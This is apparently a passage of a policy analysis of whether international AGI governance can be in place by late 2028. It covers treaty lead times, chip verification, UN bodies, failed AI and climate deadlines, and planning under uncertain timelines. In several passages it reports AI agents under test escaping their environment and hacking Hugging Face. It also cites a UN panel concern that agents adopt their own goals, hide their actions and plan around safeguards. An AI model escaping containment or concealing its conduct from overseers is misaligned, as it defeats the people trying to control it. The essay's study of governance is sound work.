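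The convention on nuclear accidents was faster still. The IAEA had already published guidelines on reporting accidents, and states turned them into a treaty after Chernobyl. Under the treaty, states only had to warn each other about radiation that might cross borders, and the IAEA already existed to pass on the warnings. With ozone, a few companies made most of the gases that damage the ozone layer and could see a way to sell substitutes.

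AI has some of these advantages:

- Few parties. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier development.
- A draft. Glenn's May 2026 slides mention work on a UN treaty at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. José Villalobos, a member of the UN expert panel that Glenn chaired, leads it.
- A shock. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
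- Verification. Inspectors could count chips and find large data centres, but they have no dependable way to check what a model will do.
- Substitutes. Narrow AI can replace AGI for some purposes, such as finding drugs, but not for a government that fears a rival will get AGI first.

Having few parties helps only if they all want an agreement, and the United States doesn't. Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country rejects "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). When almost all the leading developers are in two countries, either country can make a treaty nearly worthless by staying out.

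A shock doesn't always make governments act quickly either. Members of the World Health Organization agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021, after Covid had killed millions of people. They adopted it in May 2025, but only by leaving the dispute over sharing viruses and vaccines to a later annex, and states couldn't sign the treaty until they had agreed on that annex. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, so it is unlikely to move governments faster than Covid did.

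The UN Security Council can act more quickly than a treaty process because it can impose legal duties on every state at once. In September 2003 President Bush asked it to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. Seven months later it adopted Resolution 1540, which required all states to pass laws against that spread. A similar resolution could require national licensing of AGI, but any one of the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could veto it.

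### Failures and starting points

These cases make governments look faster than they are, because they leave out negotiations that failed or haven't finished. States spent six years negotiating inspections for the ban on biological weapons before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. 72news (2026), a Russian regional site, reports that they have put off talks on regulating AI weapons until 2028.

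In the table, one international agreement in eight took effect within three years. Counting failed attempts can only lower that share. If one attempt failed for every agreement in the table, the share would be one in sixteen. Nobody has a full list of attempts, so the true share could be higher or lower.

The choice of starting point matters at least as much. The Partial Test Ban took less than three months from the Moscow meeting, but nine and a half years from April 1954, when India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to nuclear tests. Supporters and sceptics of fast action can therefore both cite the treaty as evidence.

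The starting date for AI is just as open to choice. It could be the open letter of 2024 or the UN panel's report of April 2025, or the count may not have started, since no group of states has begun negotiating a treaty on AGI. Most of the short totals come from cases where governments had already done years of work. Governments have done some of that work on AI, including the Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024, which largely leaves out national security. They have done little on inspections, the issue that delayed the test ban.

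### How long verification would take

Even willing governments can't enforce an AI treaty until they can check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to do this. Some rely on security features inside AI chips, some on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and others on people, such as whistleblowers.

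Governments could start interviewing staff and inspecting data centres almost as soon as they agreed to. Researchers' rough estimates tend to put simple monitoring devices a year or two away and chips that can resist a determined state several years away, assuming someone pays for the work.

The chips also have to reach the data centres. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year, and that secure chips go on sale in two years and immediately replace all other production. By then the stock is four times today's, and none of it is secure. Two years later it is sixteen times today's, and three quarters of it is secure, but the remaining quarter is still four times today's entire stock. A treaty that relied on secure chips alone would leave a lot of room for cheating even four years from now, so inspectors would have to track the old chips as well.

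In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War needed less than two months to outline a system for detecting nuclear tests. But scientists were still improving and testing the seismic network for underground explosions in the 1990s. AI verification might also start with a crude system early and get a trustworthy one much later.

Checking chips is also easier than certifying safety, because certification depends on safety tests that don't exist yet. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on the Hugging Face attack. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes a concern that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The panel couldn't say whether today's safeguards will still work once agents understand them and can plan around them. A certificate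 based on those safeguards might be out of date once the next model is released, and no one can say when this problem will be solved.

### The special session

A special session is the easiest of the requests to meet. Under the General Assembly's rules, the Secretary-General must convene one within fifteen days if a majority of members ask for it. In practice, the Assembly usually wants more time to prepare. It held its June 2001 session on HIV/AIDS about eight months after deciding to, and its June 2021 session on corruption two and a half years after deciding to.

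Glenn has had trouble getting enough states to ask for the session. In September 2025 he lobbied the Assembly's incoming president, Annalena Baerbock, and The Millennium Project (2025) hoped that an informal group of countries would take up AGI. The Club of Rome later renewed the call for a session in an open letter, which Fucsko (2026) reprints in *A Necessary Precaution*. These efforts have not yet produced a session.

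Interest in AI generally has grown much faster. At this year's Assembly, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it, up from five speeches four years ago, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The meeting raised loss of control with foreign ministers, which is some of what Glenn wants from a special session. It also showed why a special session might achieve little, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

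A vote in November was another bad sign. One of the Assembly's committees approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). By contrast, 140 countries supported a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation in 2024 (Vedomosti, 2026). The November draft probably lost many Western votes because Russia wrote it, so the result is an imperfect measure of support for the UN's work. But 79 is also fewer than the 97 members who would have to request a special session, unless the Assembly votes to hold one.

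### The scientific panel

The UN has moved fastest on science. Governments promised a scientific panel on AI in September 2024, and the General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025, according to the UN. The panel presented preliminary findings in July 2026, less than two years after the promise. In its letter, the Club of Rome had expected the panel to need "a full year to produce initial results".

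The panel's job is to assess the evidence, and its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It isn't the AGI observatory that Glenn's experts asked for. It has no group on AGI, as Bengio said in the remark that Glenn relayed, and he didn't expect it to cover loss of control.

He was proved wrong within months, when the panel's first brief on a single topic, in September, was about loss of control. The brief does not predict a severe case, but it also doesn't treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The members who had resisted the subject may not have changed their minds about AGI, but they had a real incident to examine, which made the risk less hypothetical. This also suggests that a working group on AGI matters less than Glenn thinks, because the panel can study the main danger without one.

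To become an observatory, the panel would need regular information from companies about their unreleased models and a way to warn governments quickly, neither of which requires a treaty. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to share warnings about serious incidents. According to beSpacific's *UN*, the panel's next annual report will go to a second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027. If states gave the panel this extra work there, it could probably do a modest version of it by late 2028.

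### The convention

States have not yet given anyone a mandate to negotiate the framework convention. UN Secretary-General Guterres has called for work towards a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" with independent oversight, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. His proposal is fairly close to what the UN panel of experts wanted.

The climate convention is the fastest relevant case in the table. If the Assembly ordered talks on an AI convention this month and the process went equally fast, the AI convention would enter into force in March 2030. That is sixteen months after Glenn's deadline and more than three years from today.

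The climate negotiators were fast partly because they postponed the hard decisions. Their convention set no binding limits on emissions. Those came with the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in 2005, more than fourteen years after the talks began, and which the United States never ratified. An AI convention on the panel's model would also leave red lines and licensing, the parts that might prevent a disaster, to later protocols.

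A very narrow treaty could be much quicker. One requiring states to warn each other about escaped or uncontrollable AI agents would resemble the convention that followed Chernobyl, and the pledges made in Paris could serve as a first draft. The main difference is that no AI agency exists to receive the warnings, but states could give the job to an existing body, which need not take long.

### The agency

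The request for a feasibility study now has more support than the others. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with the backing of 22 leaders from 20 countries. The signatories want UN members to look into creating a body that would write common standards, make it possible to check compliance, and call a meeting of governments whenever AI passed certain levels of capability. But the call isn't binding and creates no agency, and the United States, China, Britain and France have not signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

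Its two sponsors are flexible about the form. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN but doesn't want people to reject the idea just because of the UN label. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency next year will take it up, because those groups are more focused, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Glenn has also become more flexible. His May slides propose that a "Committee of the Willing" carry out the feasibility study, so it wouldn't have to wait for every state to agree.

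A study of this kind could take a year. If the agency took as long to set up as the IAEA did, counting from the UN panel's report of April 2025, it would open in December 2028, a month after Glenn's deadline. Counting from the Finnish and Norwegian call, it would open in May 2030. Its first inspection rules would follow in 2032 or 2033.

An AI agency could take less time to set up. Several countries already have institutes that test AI models, and the agency could borrow their staff and methods. Governments might also be more frightened in 2027 than they were in 1954. But the United States sponsored the IAEA, which also offered states help they wanted with nuclear power in return for accepting inspections. An AI agency would need a similar offer, perhaps access to computing power, and the countries with most of it have not offered to share it.

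### What fits in three years

The next table gives rough personal odds of each item being in working order. These are guesses informed by the cases above, and they assume no AI disaster kills many people.

| Item | By end of November 2028 | By end of December 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study for an agency | 65% | 80% |
| Observatory, as extra work for the scientific panel | 45% | 60% |
| Special session on AGI | 35% | 50% |
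| Narrow treaty on warning of AI incidents | 15% | 25% |
| Framework convention in force | 4% | 10% |
| Certification that can detect a deceptive system | 5% | 10% |
| Licensing laws in both the United States and China | 5% | 12% |
| Agency with power to inspect in both countries | 2% | 5% |

Licensing scores low even though national laws are usually quick, because the programme needs laws in the two countries where most frontier developers work. Either legislature could pass one within two years if its leaders wanted to. New York passed a weaker law in that time, but the US federal administration still relies on companies to police themselves.

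Glenn wants both an agency and national licensing in place, and the whole programme can't be more likely than its least likely part. On these figures, the odds that he gets everything by November 2028 are below 2%, and they would still be poor if each estimate were five times too low. The plan passes the test only if its lead time is probably shorter than the window, and with a three-year window it fails by a wide margin. An agency with real inspection powers might have even odds by the late 2030s, close to the low end of the ten or twenty years Glenn originally allowed.

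A disaster would raise all these odds, but a rushed treaty can fail. In one scenario in his early paper, Glenn imagined governments rushing to write a treaty to stop a single AGI from taking over the world. The treaty had no powers of enforcement, and superintelligence emerged anyway.

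## What became of earlier deadlines

Most of what Glenn wants probably won't be ready by November 2028. If so, his deadline will join many others that have passed, for AI and for other global problems. Some were forecasts of what AI would be able to do by a certain date, and a forecast like that is wrong if the date comes and AI still can't do it. Others were deadlines for acting to prevent later harm. If one of these passes without action and no disaster follows, the warning may still have been right, because the harm may take years to appear.

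### Forecasts of human-level AI

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this prediction to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. His deadline was therefore 1980.

Simon wrote that machines would be technically capable of all the work, and in 1980 they weren't. The forecast is less bold in context, because he also expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser isn't sure that Simon meant human-level AI. But the context mainly shows that Simon expected people to still have jobs.

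The forecast most like Glenn's three years may not be genuine. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for Life magazine, quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting, within three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying it when the article came out, and later said the quotation was made up. Bert Raphael, who helped build the robot in the article, said that Darrach had invented other quotations and described demonstrations he never saw. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey. Minsky was an optimist, and wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But the evidence for the Life quotation is too weak to count 1978 as his deadline.

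The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful but still wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or sometime between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected machines to transform science by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in 1994, give or take ten years. These are slightly different events, but his estimate moved sixteen years later between 1962 and 1970.

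In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. By 2021 some programs could match radiologists at finding particular diseases on scans, but hospitals still needed radiologists. In 2025 American hospitals were short of them, and the shortage would have been worse if medical schools had taken his advice. Hinton said that year that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

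Simon's generation and Hinton both mistook success at a well-defined task for a sign that AI would soon do everything around it. Many early researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought, and Hinton treated reading scans as if it were a radiologist's whole job. Their mistake is probably the most useful lesson in the old forecasts, because anyone who extrapolates from METR's tidy software tasks to all office work could be repeating it.

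### Two AI deadlines for action

In June 2023, Matt Clifford, who advised the British prime minister on AI, warned in a television interview that within two years AI could be powerful enough to help cause attacks that kill many people. He wanted governments to start work on safety and regulation at once. Some newspapers reported this as a warning that AI might kill many people within two years, and Clifford said the headlines didn't reflect his views.

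No such attack had happened by June 2025. But Clifford was talking about what AI would make possible, and in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. His warning was therefore much more accurate than the headlines. Britain also did part of what he asked. In 2023 it hosted a summit and founded an AI safety institute, but it has not passed a law on frontier AI. Nobody can tell how much these steps reduced the danger, a common problem with warnings that people act on.

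A month after Clifford's interview, OpenAI set a goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years. It formed a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. Ten months later both men left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

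The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI hasn't missed the deadline yet, but it seems very likely to, given its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The date committed the company to very little, because it could disband the team and withdraw its computing power long before anyone could say the plan had failed.

### Three years to save the climate

Outside AI, the closest match to Glenn's claim is "Three years to safeguard our climate", which Figueres, Schellnhuber and colleagues (2017) published in Nature. Christiana Figueres led the UN's climate secretariat when countries reached the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C and if possible to 1.5°C. The article argued that if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020, the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable".

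The argument starts from a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a limit. The authors put it at between 150 and 1,050 gigatonnes. At 41 gigatonnes a year, that would last between about 4 and 26 years, so the budget wasn't due to run out in 2020. The authors chose that year because a later start would mean much steeper cuts, though the task gets harder with each year of delay rather than suddenly after 2020. With a budget of 600 gigatonnes, emissions that began falling in a straight line in 2017 could take 29 years to reach zero. Starting in 2020 would leave 23 years, and starting in 2025 would leave only 13.

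The article also set milestones for 2020. In *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (Legal Planet, June 2020), the legal scholar Jesse Reynolds compared them with the latest figures.

| Milestone for 2020 | Latest figure in June 2020 |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% in 2019 |
| No approvals of new coal plants after 2020 | 68 gigawatts of new coal capacity in 2019, with more under construction |
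| Cities upgrade 3% of buildings a year to near-zero emissions | Under 1.5% of buildings renovated at all in 2019 |
| Electric vehicles make up at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% in 2019 |
| $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion in 2018 |
| More than $810 billion a year in green bonds | Perhaps $255 billion in 2019 |

Reynolds couldn't properly check some of the others. One milestone, for example, called for policies to reduce deforestation without specifying how many countries had to adopt them. The main goal, that emissions should be falling by 2020, was technically met, but only because of the pandemic. By 2022 emissions had risen above their 2019 level.

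The plan clearly failed, but some of its goals were met just a few years late. In 2023, renewables passed 30% of electricity and electric cars passed 15% of car sales. The warning has also held up fairly well. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *We're on Track to Overshoot 1.5°C of Global Warming* calls missing the 1.5°C target inevitable, and Good Good Good's *A landmark UN report says the world will overshoot* describes a UN finding that warming will probably pass that level in 2030. This doesn't show that 2020 was the decisive year, since the target may already have been out of reach in 2017. Still, it would be a mistake to conclude that the warning was wrong because 2020 passed without a catastrophe.

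Other people stated the 2020 climate deadline more strongly than the people who proposed it. AFP's headline, *2020 deadline to avert climate catastrophe* (2017), left out the word "almost" and the steeper path that would remain if the deadline was missed. Popular Science's *Researchers say we have three years to act on climate change* quotes the trade union leader Sharan Burrow as saying that "2020 is a hard deadline" and that there would be no turning back.

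### Do deadlines backfire?

In 2018, the UN's climate science panel estimated that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) explains how this range of 12 to 34 years became "12 years" to avoid catastrophe. Journalists reported only the low end, as Glenn may have done with Schmidt's three to five years.

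Critics argue that such deadlines cause several kinds of harm. If no obvious disaster has happened by the date, people may stop believing scientists, and Reynolds thinks the damage is worse when campaigners then announce a new date. People who believe the deadline may give up once it has passed. Before then, fear of missing it could lead governments to take emergency powers or try solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). Asayama and colleagues also worry that officials will pursue the numerical target and neglect fairness, or find ways to extend the deadline, for example by letting temperatures pass the limit for a while. An easy way to extend an AGI deadline would be to raise the bar for what counts as AGI.

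The best reply is that deadlines make people concentrate, so a target can be useful even if people miss it. Even Asayama and colleagues accept that a shortage of time focuses people. Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who co-wrote the 2017 article, compared a goal of halving emissions every decade to Moore's law, the prediction that computer chips would double in power about every two years. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Turning the Climate Tide by 2020*, he suggested that such a goal could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" by mobilising inventors and investors.

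Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse tested how people react to the 12-year climate deadline, according to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. They randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to read an article with the deadline, one that mentioned and then refuted it, or nothing. Compared with people who read nothing, readers of the deadline article saw climate change as a greater threat, felt more able to do something about it and gave more support to political action. The researchers found no sign that these readers gave up. Readers of the refutation also felt more able to help, but didn't support political action significantly more than people who read nothing.

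This is decent evidence that deadlines don't immediately cause despair, but weaker evidence that they work better than other messages, because the comparison group read no article about the climate. *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support* (2021), a larger experiment with 9,911 voters in Germany and the United States, found that making the problem seem closer in time didn't increase support for climate policies. Voters who felt more urgency were more likely to support cheap policies, but not costly ones. If AI is similar, a three-year deadline might help Glenn get a feasibility study but do little for strict licensing.

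Telling people that it is already too late is probably worse than giving them a deadline. In an American experiment with 1,760 people, political independents who read a fatalistic message were less supportive of the climate parts of the Inflation Reduction Act. None of these experiments followed people until a deadline had passed, which is when a loss of credibility would appear.

Some people complain instead that campaigners never admit a deadline has passed. A writer on the website Resilience argues that the climate window "never quite closes", however much time governments waste. Moving the deadline each time keeps people from despair, but the trouble is that it also gives them no reason to hurry.

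### How much old failures prove

Every forecast that AGI, under a demanding definition, would arrive before today has failed. These forecasts would have failed whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2129, so the failures are better evidence about forecasters than about AGI. Suppose other evidence gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, and a famous scientist then announces that it will. If scientists are twice as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the chance rises to about 18%. If they are equally likely to say it either way, the chance stays at 10%. A bad record can make a date given without reasons worthless as evidence, but it doesn't lower the chance below what the other evidence supports.

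The famous failures are also a biased sample, because people remember bold predictions. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. Muehlhauser found that even in a collection of 65 published forecasts, about 70% came from just three groups of people. Cautious forecasters make mistakes too, as the expert panels did when they underestimated progress on benchmarks.

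Today's claims also rest on more evidence than Simon's did. He had a few impressive programs, whereas forecasters now have years of measurements from METR. Those measurements could still mislead, but critics have to show what is wrong with them rather than just point out that Simon was wrong in 1960.

### What makes a deadline checkable

A deadline is easier to trust if people can later check whether it was right. That requires a fixed date, a named event, a stated probability and a rule for revising the deadline.

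| Claim | Fixed date | Named event | Probability | Rule for revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A range, 1972 to 1989 | Loosely | Better than even within 100 years | None |
| Simon, 1960 | 1980 | Yes | None | None |
| Figueres and colleagues, 2017 | 2020 | Yes, for most milestones | None | None |
| Clifford, 2023 | Mid-2025 | Loosely | None | None |
| OpenAI, 2023 | July 2027 | Loosely | None | None |
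| Glenn, 2025 | November 2028, if counted from his slide | Partly | None | None |

The probability matters because a forecast that something "could" happen can never be proved wrong. Someone who gives ten unrelated deadlines a 20% chance each should expect about two of them to come true. If the forecasts were sound, there would be only about an 11% chance of all ten failing, so that result is some reason to doubt the forecaster. The empty last column is also a problem because, without a rule, people can always find a reason to move the date. *AI 2027* did better than most of these claims because its predictions were specific enough for its authors to grade.

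Anyone who sets a deadline for action should also say what people lose by missing it. To use invented numbers, Glenn could say that if no international agency can inspect the largest AI data centres by 30 November 2028, there is a 30% chance that by the end of 2030 people will no longer be able to shut down the most capable systems. He could add that he would move both dates a year later if AI still fails most day-long research tasks at the end of 2027. His real numbers might turn out to be as wrong as Good's, but other people could dispute them now and check them later.

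## How to decide when the length of the window is unknown

Even if Glenn attached a probability to his deadline, governments would have to decide what to do without knowing how much time they have. The obvious method, planning to be ready by the median date of the best available forecast, can go badly wrong even when the forecast is good.

### Why the median isn't enough

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) uses a forecast that Kokotajlo held early this year to illustrate the problem. The forecast implied a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. The next term was the most likely and contained the median, but under this forecast a government that prepared only for that term would have had a 65% chance of being wrong.

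Acting too early and acting too late also do different amounts of harm. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as normal because the experts also find it credible that it won't. A precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking whenever the chance of needing it is above 5%, or above 10% if it works only half the time. Either threshold can be met even if the median eruption date is many years away.

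*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), an essay on career planning, warns that this reasoning "can justify almost anything", and recommends only steps that would be worth taking even if nothing transformative happened for fifteen years. For a government, training officials to understand AI and protecting hospitals from hackers would pass this test, but a ban on large training runs probably wouldn't. The test is too strict to be the only rule, since some protection against disaster is expensive and useful only if the danger is real, but it is a good guide to what to do first.

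Waiting for better forecasts is risky. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until shortly before the events, when only the crudest responses will still be possible.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the window closes in one, three or ten years, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. A government can adopt emergency measures, which take up to a year and achieve 30% of what is needed. It can pass a binding law, which takes 2.5 years and achieves 50%, or negotiate a treaty, which takes four years and achieves 80%. All these numbers are invented, and four years is optimistic for a treaty with real powers.

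If a measure that isn't ready when the window closes achieves nothing, its expected value is

*v* = *a* × P(*L* ≤ *W*),

where *a* is what it achieves when ready and, as before, *L* is its lead time and *W* the length of the window. Emergency measures are ready in every case, so they are worth 0.3. The law is ready unless the window closes after one year, which makes it worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The treaty is ready only in the ten-year case, but it achieves so much more that it is also worth 0.4.

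The table also includes a more pessimistic set of chances (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2) and the results if a slowdown adds two years to every window. The bottom row assumes that the government pursues all three measures at once and that they overlap, so only the most effective one that is ready counts.

| | First chances | First chances, two extra years | Gloomier chances | Gloomier chances, two extra years |
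|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Binding law | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Treaty | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| All three | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The median alone doesn't determine the best choice. With chances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the median window is three years and the law is the best single measure, at 0.4. With chances of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45, the median is still three years, but the law is now the worst measure, at 0.275, and the treaty is the best, at 0.36. A law that takes 2.5 years suits a three-year window, but it has little point if the window will almost certainly be much shorter or much longer.

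Doing all three is better than doing any one of them under both sets of chances, because each covers a case that the others handle badly. Even if the extra work delayed the law by more than six months, so that it missed the three-year window, doing all three would still be worth 0.55 under the first set of chances. The treaty could be years late and still be ready in the ten-year case, so officials who are short of time should usually put the law first.

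A slowdown helps most when time is short. Two extra years raise the portfolio's value by 0.13 under the first set of probabilities and by 0.20 under the more pessimistic set. They add nothing to the value of emergency measures, which would have been ready anyway, but they triple the value of the treaty under the pessimistic set. A slowdown is therefore worth much less to a government that has no slow projects, such as a treaty, under way.

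### What the example leaves out

An attempt to arrange a slowdown might fail. Suppose the attempt takes up so much of the legislature's time that the law is seven months late. Under the first set of chances, the portfolio is then worth 0.70 if the slowdown succeeds and 0.55 if it fails, compared with 0.61 if nobody tries. The attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 40%.

Delay also makes people wait longer for whatever good AGI would do. Suppose that achieving everything needed would lower the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. The 0.13 that a slowdown adds would then lower it by 1.3 points. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord equates a 1% chance of extinction with about 80 million expected deaths, so the slowdown would save roughly 100 million lives in expectation, not counting future generations. About 60 million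 people die each year. If AGI would quickly prevent a tenth of those deaths, about 12 million people would die because of a two-year delay, far fewer than the slowdown would save. But if achieving everything needed would lower the risk by only one point, the slowdown would save about 10 million, nearly as many as would die because of the delay.

The example also treats unfinished work as worthless. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that incomplete research on AI safety can still be useful, because capable AI could take it up later. A half-negotiated treaty might also be useful, since governments could sign the draft in a crisis, as they did after Chernobyl with guidelines that already existed. If the unfinished treaty were worth even 0.2 when the window closed after three years, the treaty's value under the first set of chances would rise from 0.40 to 0.46, higher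 than the law's.

### How much weight short windows deserve

Many people who work on AI risk think that short windows deserve more attention than their probability would justify. In a reply to *Broad Timelines*, one reader argues that short windows are more dangerous, that fewer people are preparing for them, and that they are easier to plan for because the world will still look like today's. The reader adds that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, whereas long-term projects are less useful if it arrives early.

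If the window is ten years, people in 2030 can also do some of the work, and they will know more about the technology, whereas if it is one year, only people working now can help. This argument is weaker for anything with a long lead time. In the ten-year case, work on the invented treaty could start almost six years from now and still finish in time, but work on an inspection agency that takes a decade to set up has to start now.

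The main argument on the other side is that people can't achieve much in a year. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds that money, trained researchers and knowledge grow over time. It estimates that the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, resources would grow two- to sixfold in eight years.

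Forethought also roughly estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden change in 2027 would be more likely to leave a few people in control. On these estimates, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. The authors think that experienced researchers and policymakers probably can, but that funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. They admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

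One way to combine these arguments is to multiply the chance of each window by how much good an hour's work does if that window is the real one, then divide effort in proportion to the results. With the first set of chances, suppose an hour does three times as much good in the one-year case as in the ten-year case, and twice as much in the three-year case. The one-year window should then get about 35% of the effort instead of 20%. If an hour does only half as much good in the one-year case as in the other two, because there is so little time to use the results, that window should get just 11%. People disagree mostly about these multipliers, which nobody has measured.

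The answer also depends on who is deciding. Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI risk may do too little work whose benefits take five years or more to arrive. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. In the interview he says that a project that loses half its value this way can still be the best choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. He wants people to specialise, so that somebody is preparing for each plausible date. That seems right for governments too. A cybersecurity agency can work on next year's dangers while diplomats work on a treaty, without either having to settle when AGI will arrive.

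### Collingridge's dilemma

Acting early has a drawback that the example ignores by assuming that governments know what is needed. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why they often don't. Genus and Stirling quote his argument in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is new and easy to change, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

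*AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* (Shen, 2026) argues that AI makes the Collingridge dilemma worse because it changes quickly, is hard to inspect and spreads across many industries. Both halves of the dilemma may even apply to AI at once. Nobody has seen what AGI would do, but companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on building it and would resist giving it up. A gigawatt data centre has all four of Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

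In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson reviews decades of experience and finds that governments have often managed such risks well despite the dilemma. New kinds of car and factory still emitted familiar pollutants, so regulators could understand the harm without understanding every detail of the technology. Civil nuclear power, which Collingridge thought showed the dilemma most strongly, has had few deadly accidents. Its risks were hard to calculate, but there were few plants, competent organisations ran most of them, and almost everyone agreed on the need for strict control.

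Frontier AI is also run at few sites by technically skilled operators, which should make it easier to control. But it lacks the agreement on strict control, and Parson lists AI among the technologies that are hard to manage because the term covers so many different things. He also warns that letting problems grow and then catching up, as governments did with polluting cars, works only if nature doesn't suddenly collapse in the meantime. After a permanent loss of control over AI, it would be too late to catch up.

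Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply, which favours low fixed costs and having several options. According to Genus and Stirling, he also thought people should avoid decisions they can't take in small steps. Building a system that might be able to take over the world is such a decision, but so is giving a single agency permanent control over AI.

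### The case against haste

Governments in a hurry may regulate the wrong thing. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), officials in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. Rules can also go out of date. Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation* describes how generative AI made China's early AI rules outdated, including their terminology.

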